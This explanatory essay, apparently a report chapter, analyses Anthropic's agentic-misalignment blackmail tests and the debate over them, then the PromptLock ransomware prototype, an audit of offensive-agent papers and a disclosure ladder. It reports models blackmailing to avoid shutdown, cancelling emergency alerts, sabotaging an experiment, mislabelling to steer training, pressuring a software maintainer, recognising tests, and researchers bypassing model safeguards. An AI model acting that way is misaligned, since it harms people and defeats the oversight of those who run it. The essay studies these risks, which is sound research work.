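Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced the harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate under both pressures fell from 96% to 75%. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the agent could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Of the ten models for which Anthropic reported results, seven cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs. Anthropic calls this scenario "extremely contrived" and says it wanted to find out whether models had any limit they would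 not cross.

### When the model suspected a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic therefore ran Claude Opus 4 through the blackmail scenario another 500 times, this time instructing it to consider first whether the situation was an evaluation or real.

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
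| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | Not reported |

Anthropic infers that its tests may underestimate misconduct, because a more convincing scenario might produce more of it. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign whether the model judged the scenario to be real. The reasoning behind a judgment that it was real may also have made blackmail more likely for some other reason. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions.

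Asking the model whether its situation was real also seems to have reduced blackmail. Even if it had blackmailed Kyle in every run where it gave no verdict, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or 96% in the main experiments. An agent that considers whether its situation is real may behave better, whatever it concludes.

### Why Anthropic released the code

Anthropic published the code for the experiments and a 14-part appendix so that other researchers could repeat the work, make the scenarios more realistic and look for better safeguards. Releasing the code also let critics examine the wording of the prompts, on which much of the later argument depends.

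The blackmail scene gives a criminal almost no help, since someone who already knows a damaging secret does not need an AI agent to write the threat. The blueprint scene is somewhat more sensitive because the models had no proof that the request came from a real rival company, and Anthropic concluded that the models were vulnerable to scams. But companies that deploy agents need that warning and can act on it by limiting what an agent can read and send.

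The greater harm from publishing the scene is to the test itself, because a model trained after June 2025 may have encountered the scene in its training data and may recognise it. For most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of how it reduced the behaviour, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had completed pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, before the blackmail study came out, so they could not have learned about the scene at that stage. A private scene would stay useful for longer, but outsiders would have to trust the company's account of it.

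### From one scene to millions of tasks

A staged scene can matter even if the behaviour it shows is very rare, because companies may use agents for an enormous number of tasks. The expected number of blackmail attempts is the number of tasks multiplied by the blackmail rate, added up over the different kinds of situation:

*expected attempts = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃*

Here each *n* is the number of tasks of one kind, and each *r* is the rate of blackmail in tasks of that kind. Suppose that agents carry out 100 million tasks a month, with these invented figures:

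| Kind of task | Tasks a month | Blackmail rate | Expected attempts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical to the staged scene | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| A person blocks the agent's goal and the agent has some hold over that person, but honest options remain | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Ordinary work | About 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The total is about 12 attempts a month, and the staged scene accounts for less than one of them. Most come from the 1,000 tasks that only partly resemble it. These tasks would produce 1,000 attempts a month if there were 100,000 of them, and one attempt every ten months if there were ten. The rate at which agents choose blackmail matters just as much, because these tasks would produce no attempts if agents always took the honest option.

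Anthropic measured rates like the 80% in the first row, but the answer depends mainly on the second row, which it did not measure. Its control runs are not enough to determine the third row either. A model that blackmailed people in 3% of ordinary tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without blackmailing anyone. One hundred clean runs are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 3%, but they cannot show whether it is one in a thousand or one in 100 million.

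A test scenario is more informative about real use if the behaviour continues without the scenario's odd details. Claude Opus 4 partly met this standard, since it still blackmailed Kyle when it had no assigned goal. But Anthropic also says that models preferred ethical options when they had them, which suggests that blackmail is much less common in the situations people are more likely to encounter.

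The scene can also be evidence about how well training worked, even if nothing like it ever happens. Anthropic had tried to train its models not to harm people, and the training failed here. The same weakness could produce other kinds of misconduct, or become more dangerous in a more capable model. This inference is also weaker if the scene is very strange, because the strangeness may have made the model behave unusually.

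In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no real case of this kind of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, reports at least one similar case since then. A volunteer who helps to maintain matplotlib, a free software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The case involved neither a secret nor a threatened shutdown, so it belongs in the second row of the table. It shows that such attempts can happen, but not how often agents make them, because nobody knows how many agents met a similar rejection and did nothing.

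### The objection that the choice was contrived

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised the blackmail study in a July 2025 review of research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of bad aims by AI systems. They object that the researchers built an unethical route to a goal, closed off the alternatives and then called it scheming when the model took that route. They accept that the result shows models can behave harmfully, but argue that it reveals little about how inclined models are to do so, because the same model might have behaved well in a more natural scenario.

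Anthropic had conceded much of this in the study, writing that real deployments offer more options and that it did not expect such behaviour to be common. It said it had closed off the alternatives to concentrate the misconduct in one form that was easy to count and to make the models easier to compare.

Anthropic's main defence is that a well-trained model should not blackmail anyone, even in an absurd situation. Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, made this argument in a dispute with the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Hubinger in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, writing that Nostalgebraist seemed to think blackmail would be the right choice in some sufficiently extreme situation. A person might sometimes be justified in breaking a rule under extreme pressure, but an email agent usually cannot check whether the emergency it reads about is real. If extreme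 circumstances can persuade the agent to blackmail someone, a person could get it to do so by inventing them.

This defence justifies running the test, but it does not show that the result predicts how models will behave in real use. The essay *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes making such results more predictive by timing how long it takes people to get a model to blackmail someone. A blackmail rate of 96% is more worrying if a tester reaches it within ten minutes than if it takes weeks of revising prompts.

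### The objection that the prompts led the model

Researchers can also lead a model towards an answer without ordering it to do anything. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof, but was responding to its trainer, who unknowingly signalled when to stop by breathing out. They say the wording of the blackmail scene put strong pressure on the model and encouraged the unethical choice. If the model was only following the goal in its instructions, the result is much less alarming.

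They add that a menacing story can make an ordinary conflict between instructions look sinister. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered between two desserts after researchers told it to recommend one and also said the other was better. Some shutdown experiments have the same structure, with one instruction to finish a task and another to stop.

Anthropic recognised part of the problem. It warned that the important emails sat close together, and that a model might have used the affair because it seemed to be there for a purpose. It called this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage should eventually go off.

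But the simplest version of the objection, that the models were following instructions, cannot explain all of the runs. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle without an assigned goal, and it often did so after being explicitly told not to use personal affairs as leverage. Following instructions remains a good explanation for GPT-4.1, which stopped completely when the goal was removed. The Chekhov's gun effect could still have influenced both models, since the affair and the approaching shutdown remained in the emails.

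The dessert example also helps explain why Anthropic chose a lurid story. According to Willison (2026), a member of the company's alignment science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A test about desserts might have isolated the same conflict more cleanly, but would have persuaded very few officials that agents could be dangerous.

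### The objection about anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about striking anecdotes applies most clearly to a story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

This complaint applies less to the blackmail study, which reports rates for 16 models, compares them with control conditions and supplies the code. Its transcripts are still selected examples. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emails Kyle's wife while posing as an automated security system, but the study does not report how often that happened.

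The percentages are also limited because they come from several variations on a few basic stories. Running one scene 100 times gives a precise rate for that scene, but not for others. Testing a hundred different office conflicts ten times each would have revealed more about how widely the behaviour occurs.

Some researchers reply that a single example is enough when the worst case could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to such a risk, and that fast progress in AI sometimes justifies early publication. But they argue that the standard of proof should not be lower for more important dangers, because work that turns out not to be credible damages the whole field.

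In their follow-up, Lynch and colleagues, one of whom works at AISI, meet some of these demands. They give confidence intervals, publish all the transcripts, and warn that the scenarios came from a deliberate search for failures. But they still begin each case with the clearest transcript they found.

### The objection to human-like language

Anthropic wrote that models "intentionally" chose harmful actions and understood the ethical problem. Summerfield and colleagues object that such words suggest stable beliefs and desires, while a language model can take on many roles. They compare it to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance does not reveal what he wants or how he will behave after the play.

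Anthropic's evidence that the models acted intentionally is their written reasoning, in which they often called blackmail unethical and then recommended it. This counts against an accidental error, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to survive. Anthropic could not determine how much of the behaviour came from self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion that the scene was staged. Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated* reports that company researchers later examined an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found an internal pattern that made blackmail more likely. They labelled the pattern "desperation", but the label does not establish that the model felt anything.

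The Next Web (2026) points out that a blackmail letter would do Kyle the same harm whether it came from a real drive to survive or from an imitation of one. The distinction matters more for predicting when an agent would blackmail someone. An agent with a lasting aim might look for leverage in many situations, while one continuing a familiar story would probably need a situation that resembles it.

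### What later models did

*Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version of Anthropic's 2026 account, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has blackmailed anyone in this test. Some of these scores are more trustworthy than others.

The blackmail test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the least informative. Anthropic had trained both on artificial scenes similar to the test, and Kutasov and colleagues say they were the only released models trained this way. Both models also often recognised tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic withheld the full results of Haiku 4.5's blackmail tests because the model showed so many signs of recognising them, according to a passage from its safety report that Willison quotes. The company did not trust the results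 to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic researchers found internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content that became active when the model read the blackmail emails. Suppressing these patterns increased misconduct in some cases. According to Lynch and colleagues, suppressing the signs of test awareness in a later experiment raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from zero to about 7%. Test recognition therefore explains some of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because 7% is far below the 2025 rates. However, the suppression may not have removed all recognition of the test.

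The scores from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train those models on imitations of the test. Their pretraining data may still have included the published scenario, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that a score of zero does not guarantee safety in other situations.

The 2026 follow-up supports that caution. In one new scene, an agent objected to an experiment at an AI company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. In another test, models had to label whether a second model had obeyed its instructions. When the researchers said the truthful label would help train future models out of refusing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 16.7%. Lynch and colleagues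 did not repeat the original blackmail scene on other developers' newer models, so their results do not show whether those models have improved in the same way.

### Anthropic's explanation of the cause

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have failed to cover situations like this one. They now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety examples were ordinary chats without tool use. Those examples didn't cover acting as an agent with a mailbox, so the model relied on patterns from pretraining. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character in such a story might.

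Several experiments support this account:

- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scene about sabotaging research when the agent had a name other than Claude.
- Training on examples in which a model simply declined to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about ethics to the examples reduced it to about 3%.
- Training on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas achieved a similar improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in those examples was only an adviser.
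- Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI characters, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The experiments are good evidence that wider safety training helps, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem. Stories about good behaviour could improve a model even if it had learned its bad behaviour from accounts of human blackmailers. The researchers did not remove stories about evil AI from pretraining to see whether the blackmail disappeared.

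Anthropic's explanation brings it closer to its critics, who had described the models as playing roles, but the two sides still disagree about how reassuring this is. If an agent can take on the role of a blackmailer because its situation resembles a story, its developer has a safety problem even if the agent has no lasting wish to survive.

### Three headlines

Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), published after the first report in May, has an accurate headline. The words "in simulations" prevent the most serious misunderstanding, that Claude had blackmailed a real person. Someone who read only the headline would still not know that the researchers had closed off Claude's other options.

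In June, a VentureBeat headline gave a blackmail rate of "up to 96%". The number is correct for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under both pressures. Stated without those conditions, it could suggest that an ordinary office agent would blackmail its manager almost every time, but the rate was zero when the researchers removed both pressures. The article also says that the systems "deliberately chose" harm, and Anthropic used much the same language. Fortune's (2025) coverage of the study did explain that the tests limited the models' choices.

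The third headline, Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), gives only the most colourful part of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic thinks that such stories supplied the behaviour, but it also blames its own safety training for failing to cover agents that use tools, which is the problem it could most easily fix.

After the first wave of coverage, Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other AI companies from being as open. Anthropic still went on to publish the larger study, its code and the 2026 transcripts. The effect on other companies is harder to judge, because companies rarely announce a decision not to publish such a test.

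## Research prototypes that attack computer systems

Anthropic could publish its blackmail tests in full because they contained almost nothing a criminal could use. Security researchers often face a harder choice about what to publish, because many of them build agents that break into computers, and anyone who obtained a copy could use it to attack a real target.

In August 2025 the news media mistook a research prototype for the work of criminals. ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment. Researchers at New York University (NYU) had built PromptLock, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to test whether such a threat was feasible.

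### How PromptLock reached a public database

The NYU team began work in late July 2025 and finished its evaluation by the end of August, according to the university's student newspaper (Washington Square News, 2025). Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, told CyberScoop that the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a Google website that scans files for malware, during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). The researchers did not clearly mark the upload as academic work, according to iTnews (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*).

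Security companies search VirusTotal for new threats. Anton Cherepanov, the ESET researcher who found PromptLock, called the site one of the company's key sources of malicious samples in an interview with ESET. *PromptLock* (2025), an alert from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates the discovery to 25 August. ESET announced it in a series of posts on X. Paganini (2025) reported the posts on 27 August in *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware*. All ESET knew about the program's origin was that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

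ESET did not realize that academics had written the files, but it described them in its announcement as a proof of concept or a work in progress and said it had not seen them in any actual attack. Later accounts exaggerate ESET's mistake. iTnews, which heard the story from NYU, reported that ESET had taken the files for working ransomware made by criminals.

NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, states in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that ESET learned the ransomware's origin two days after announcing its discovery. ESET dated the correction on its website 3 September, a week after its press release. In it, ESET said that researchers behind an academic study had been in touch and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples it had found. ESET still maintained that it had found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

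Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because the coverage prompted people to start discussing defences. He acknowledged that the story had spread widely because the media presented the program as a threat already in use. This is a poor example for other researchers, because analysts spend time on a false alarm and may take the next warning less seriously. The team could have avoided most of the confusion by naming the university in the file. If a label would have spoiled the test, a private message to the main antivirus companies soon afterwards would have worked nearly as well.

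### What the team withheld

Raz told CyberScoop that the team was keeping back a significant amount of material, including scripts, the requests the program sent to the AI model, and records of the program's behaviour, in case attackers used it. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) write that they never deployed the material outside controlled test environments and that "no usable ransomware samples were released".

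The upload makes that statement hard to accept without qualification. ESET obtained copies from VirusTotal and published digital fingerprints for seven files. The statement can still be true if "usable" is read strictly, since the program does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. But the team had lost control of who could examine the program.

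The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation helped fund the project, but the federal rules on dangerous pathogen research do not cover such software. Raz and colleagues refer to "strict institutional ethical guidelines" without naming anyone who reviewed the work.

### How far the correction travelled

Several specialist publications carried the correction. Infosecurity Magazine added a note to its original report explaining that the program came from NYU. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), the OECD's entry in a public database of AI incidents, also names the university and classifies the program as a hazard because it had harmed nobody.

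The first version continued to appear elsewhere. On 5 September, two days after ESET's correction, Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) presented the program as a turning point in cybercriminals' methods. In October, *When AI Turns Against Us* (2025), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, used "the first AI-powered ransomware" as an example of people turning AI into a weapon. The software company Splunk has published both versions. Its blog post *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains that the program was part of an academic study, but its *Analytics Story*, a reference page for defenders, introduced it in July 2026 as a proof of concept that ESET had identified. ESET's press release of 27 August 2025 still opened with the original announcement a year later, with no correction at the top.

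These examples are too few to show what share of readers saw the correction, but they suggest why the first version lasted. ESET stood by the phrase "first known AI-powered ransomware", which is arguably accurate even for a laboratory prototype. Publications could therefore repeat it without making a factual error, even though readers would naturally assume that a criminal had written the ransomware.

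### An audit of 54 papers on attacking agents

Other researchers who build attacking agents also tend to explain how they protected their experiments but write much less about protecting the public. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, not including Ransomware 3.0. Each paper presents an agent for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.

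Happe and Cito collected the papers in June 2026. A keyword search of Scopus, a database of published research, returned 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Much of this work appears only as preprints, so they also checked 186 papers that cite either of two influential early studies, and found 19 more. To qualify, a paper had to present a language-model agent as its main contribution and report an experiment in which the agent carried out steps of an attack. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write attack code.

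They then scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the 2026 rules of leading security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 US government guide to ethics in computing research. For most points, the score was explicit, partial or absent. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two AI models coded the same papers using the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. Five of the 54 papers are Happe and Cito's own, and they mark these in their appendix.

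| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment, such as a sandbox | 91% |
| The risk that others could misuse the agent | 57% |
| Release of the code (39%) or of offensive prompts without the full code (11%) | 50% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| Getting round an AI model's safeguards | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding code or restricting access for security reasons | 7% |
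| Telling the model's provider about a safeguard bypass | 0% |

A sandbox keeps an agent from damaging other computers during the experiment, but not after a stranger downloads the code and runs the agent elsewhere. Happe and Cito therefore distinguish protecting the experiment from protecting the public.

The gap between 57% and 15% depends heavily on how they defined a concrete measure. They counted a paper if it reported a flaw or bypass to the company responsible, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI agents. Eight papers (15%) did at least one of these. Counting general advice as well, such as removing unneeded software, raises the share to 33%. They also made a deliberately generous estimate that counted all unreleased code as a precaution and any laboratory safeguard as recognition of the risk. By that estimate, 96% of papers recognised the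 risk and 70% acted on it.

Of the 31 papers that discussed misuse, 15 offered no countermeasures, not even general advice. Papers that released code or offensive prompts were more likely to mention misuse (70%) than papers that released neither (44%).

Nine teams bypassed a model's safeguards and none reported telling the provider, which is surprising because reporting a bypass takes little effort. Three papers do describe contacting providers about dangerous abilities the teams had observed.

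### What written statements cannot show

Happe and Cito examined what researchers wrote, which may differ from what the researchers did. For example, a team might have warned a model's provider without mentioning it. Happe and Cito treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting, not as evidence of misconduct. In 43% of the papers, the researchers do not discuss whether their code is available. Some may have kept it private for safety, and others may never have prepared it for release.

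A reassuring statement can also mislead an auditor. An auditor who relied on the ethics section of *Ransomware 3.0*, for example, would record that the team had released no usable samples and would have no reason to check VirusTotal for them.

Counting statements also does not measure danger. Suppose one team releases an agent that can use only old, well-known methods, while another keeps its code private but explains a powerful new method in its paper. The audit would score the second team's release decision higher, even though its paper might help attackers more. The audit also did not check whether anyone had committed crimes with the 21 agents whose code is public.

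### What six security conferences require

Computer security researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so conference reviewers can demand precautions, as journal editors can in biology. The audit compares the 2026 rules of six conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), its European counterpart (EuroS&P), ACM CCS, NDSS and ACM AsiaCCS. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference requires the item only in certain cases or merely encourages it.

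| Requirement | USENIX | S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
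| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Disclosure of ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Power to reject on ethical grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

USENIX made the most detailed demands. Its call for the 2026 conference required an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page, and authors had to attest that they had read the guidelines and believed their research was ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. USENIX's instructions also required accepted papers to include the analysis or justify a different approach to the ethics.

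The USENIX analysis starts with the people whom the research may affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that authors cannot assess the effects of their work until they know who might experience them. For an attacking agent, that includes people whose computers a criminal could attack with it. Only 31% of the audited papers considered adversaries.

The other conferences required less. S&P insisted on an ethics section, but most of what it had to cover depended on the circumstances. CCS required one only where the research raised ethical issues, and referred authors to the USENIX guidelines. NDSS told authors to anticipate harm from publication as well as from the experiment. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS gave only a sentence or two of guidance, so authors have to guess what would satisfy a reviewer.

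Even the USENIX rule on reducing harm allowed authors who had no measures to offer to list the remaining risks instead. Happe and Cito therefore expect many papers to satisfy the new rules by describing the danger better, without adding protection against it.

In the call for its 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, although the organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis. Authors must still include an appendix on open science, and USENIX will accept a paper only if they publish whatever code and data can safely be public. They may withhold material, such as the code for an attacking agent, because of "adversarial risk" if they explain why.

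Rejecting a paper has limited effect. By the time reviewers see it, the team has built the agent, just as the bird flu teams had finished their experiments before the US biosecurity board met. Authors can also publish without a conference. USENIX lets them post a preprint during review, and rejection does not take it down.

### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

Coordinated disclosure is an older method of limiting the harm from publication, which the Paraphrase team borrowed from computer security for the DNA-screening flaw it found. Under the alternative, full disclosure, a researcher publishes a flaw at once to warn users and pressure the maker. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that many security practitioners advocated full disclosure, while software makers and national emergency response teams preferred coordination.

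Coordinated disclosure suits a particular flaw in a particular product. A penetration-testing agent uses general methods and tools to look for weaknesses in whatever system its operator chooses. Happe and colleagues consider coordinated disclosure practically infeasible for the agent itself, because there is no single company to warn and no patch to wait for.

Coordinated disclosure still works for specific flaws that an agent finds along the way. Only one of the 54 audited papers reported such flaws, and its team disclosed them to the makers. Happe and Cito want researchers to treat safeguard bypasses the same way, giving the model's provider time to respond before publication. Warning the provider would achieve less for an open-weight model like the one in PromptLock, because the provider could improve only the next version.

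The NYU team could still have warned antivirus companies privately. The companies could then have started work on detecting similar programs, even though they could not have prevented someone from building one.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that defenders need attack tools to find weaknesses before criminals do. Professional testing is expensive, and Happe and colleagues cite an estimate from ISC2, an association of security professionals, that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. An agent released for free could test the systems of a school or small company that would otherwise go without testing. In 39 of the 54 audited papers, the authors named easing the shortage of testers or widening access to security as a benefit of their work. Publishing the code also lets other researchers check whether an agent works as well as its makers report.

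Defenders who rely on a company for access to a tool can be refused help when they need it. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, staff there tried to investigate using Anthropic's Opus model. Its safeguards blocked the request, so they used an open-weight model instead. This case involved access to a model rather than to an attacking agent, but the same problem could arise with any tool whose owner decides who may use it.

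The other main argument is that attackers already have such tools. In the same month that ESET announced PromptLock, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Google later observed attackers deploying malware that uses language models, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. By July 2026, an AI model had carried out all of a documented ransomware operation known as JadePuffer. There is no public evidence that any of these attackers learned from the NYU prototype, and the criminal Anthropic described was active before PromptLock became news.

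These cases are good evidence that secrecy at NYU could not have kept the idea from criminals, but weaker evidence that withholding ready-made code makes no difference. Some attackers can build an agent themselves, but published code would still help those in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the code but not to write it.

### The case against

An attacking agent can become more dangerous after its release without any change to its code, because its operator can connect it to a newer AI model. Happe and colleagues report that one of their prototypes succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with models released from around November 2025. Researchers often assure readers that their agent is too weak for real crime, but they can vouch only for the models they tested, and they cannot recall the code later. Only two of the 54 audited papers acknowledged that better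 models would increase the potential for abuse.

If the model supplies most of an agent's ability, however, a criminal with a strong model may not need the published code. Withholding the code is therefore most useful while it adds skills that the available models lack.

Safety features in the code offer little protection against deliberate misuse. Some agents require a person's approval for each attack, which prevents accidents when the operator is honest, but a criminal can approve the attack or remove the approval step from the code.

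Wider access to attack tools can also overwhelm the people who repair software. The share of valid security reports sent to cURL, a networking tool in billions of devices, fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025 as people submitted flaws that AI models had made up. The volunteers who maintain cURL stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The reports later improved so much that the volunteers were spending hours a day on good ones, which is better for security but still a burden on a small project.

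Defenders can sometimes benefit from these systems without open release. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Much of the increase came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. However, selection favours well-connected organisations, and a small company may wait a long time for access.

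Happe and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritise defence and control access to the attacking parts of their work. That seems right for a program like PromptLock, because few people outside the companies that build defences have a legitimate need for working ransomware, and a research team could contact those companies directly. The case for releasing an ordinary penetration-testing agent is stronger because people can routinely use one to check their own networks. It is stronger still if the agent relies on known methods and its makers also publish advice on detecting it.

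### A ladder between openness and secrecy

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more formal way to make these choices. The proposal dates from July 2026 and is part of a code of conduct for research on AI safety. It includes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, evaluation methods, overall results, and data where the law allows |
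| L1, public with redactions | The same material without the prompts, model files or attack details that would add to someone's abilities, plus a recorded reason for the cuts |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who want to repeat or challenge the work and who accept conditions |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or defences exist |

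The ladder separates the evidence for a claim from the means of doing harm. Navaie compares this with medicine, where companies publish a drug's trial plan and side effects but not how to manufacture it.

A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who has no connection with the study, and an outside expert on the subject. The members would have to record five things:

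- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of the ladder they chose
- when, or under what conditions, they would reconsider

They would then sign a public log that lists the kinds of material withheld without revealing the contents. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a new committee would review it, with at least half its members new to the case. These rules address a weakness of ordinary ethics statements, which allow a team to cite safety as its reason for secrecy without having to explain further.

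The design has some problems. Levels L0 to L2 determine who can see the material and L3 determines when, so a team that wants to share data with defenders now and the public later needs two levels at once. The lead researcher also helps judge their own work. In a company, the internal safety team may replace the outside expert when the subject is proprietary, and Navaie requires a named external reviewer only for more consequential claims. A company could therefore make a lower-stakes decision without involving anyone from outside.

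### PromptLock on the ladder

Navaie does not discuss PromptLock, but the ladder is easy to apply to it:

| Material | What the NYU team did | A reasonable level |
|---|---|---|
| Overall results and the warning | Published them | L0 |
| Scripts and requests to the AI model | Withheld them | L1, with a recorded reason and a date for review |
| Records of the program's behaviour | Withheld them | L2 for companies that build defences, then L3 |
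| The program itself | Uploaded it to VirusTotal without a clear label | L2 for vetted researchers and antivirus companies |

The team's stated policy comes closest to L1. The most debatable choice was to withhold the behavioural records from everyone, because antivirus companies could have used them to recognise similar programs. Controlled access would have let those companies use the records without handing them to attackers. Uploading the program itself had a similar effect, since security companies could obtain copies, but nobody had vetted the recipients or told them what the program was.

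Navaie also wants researchers to publish digital fingerprints of their important files in a public log, so that outsiders can detect later changes. Such a log might have prevented the false alarm, although a clear label would have been simpler. ESET could have compared its samples with NYU's fingerprints and found the source immediately, but only if NYU had published them before the upload. The ladder mainly concerns what researchers release at publication.

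There is no public sign that any conference, funder or laboratory has adopted the ladder. Navaie describes the wider code as a proposal that still needs validation. So far, Navaie's team has tested only the code's scoring system, not the committee or the levels of disclosure. The team applied the system to eight well-known papers, and a second person scored three of them. A trial with a real conference, funder or laboratory is the last of four planned stages.

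Navaie doubts that laboratories will adopt the code voluntarily, because the extra work would slow them down but not their competitors. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by imposing the same duties on everyone who submits a paper. USENIX already requires authors to explain why they are withholding material, which resembles the recorded reason at L1, but it does not require a committee to sign the explanation or set a date for reconsidering it.

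## Demonstrations for a limited audience

Navaie designed the disclosure ladder for researchers who publish their work. Other demonstrators show a danger only to people who might act on it. The nonprofit CivAI did this with officials in Washington, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt did it with a newspaper. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model itself, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. All three kept dangerous material from the public, but this also made their conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

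### An app for officials in Washington

Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara started CivAI in 2023 to teach people about AI through live software. The organisation says it has given more than 100 briefings since then (CivAI). Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* lists CivAI audiences including staff of the US standards agency NIST, state lawmakers and police from the Washington area.

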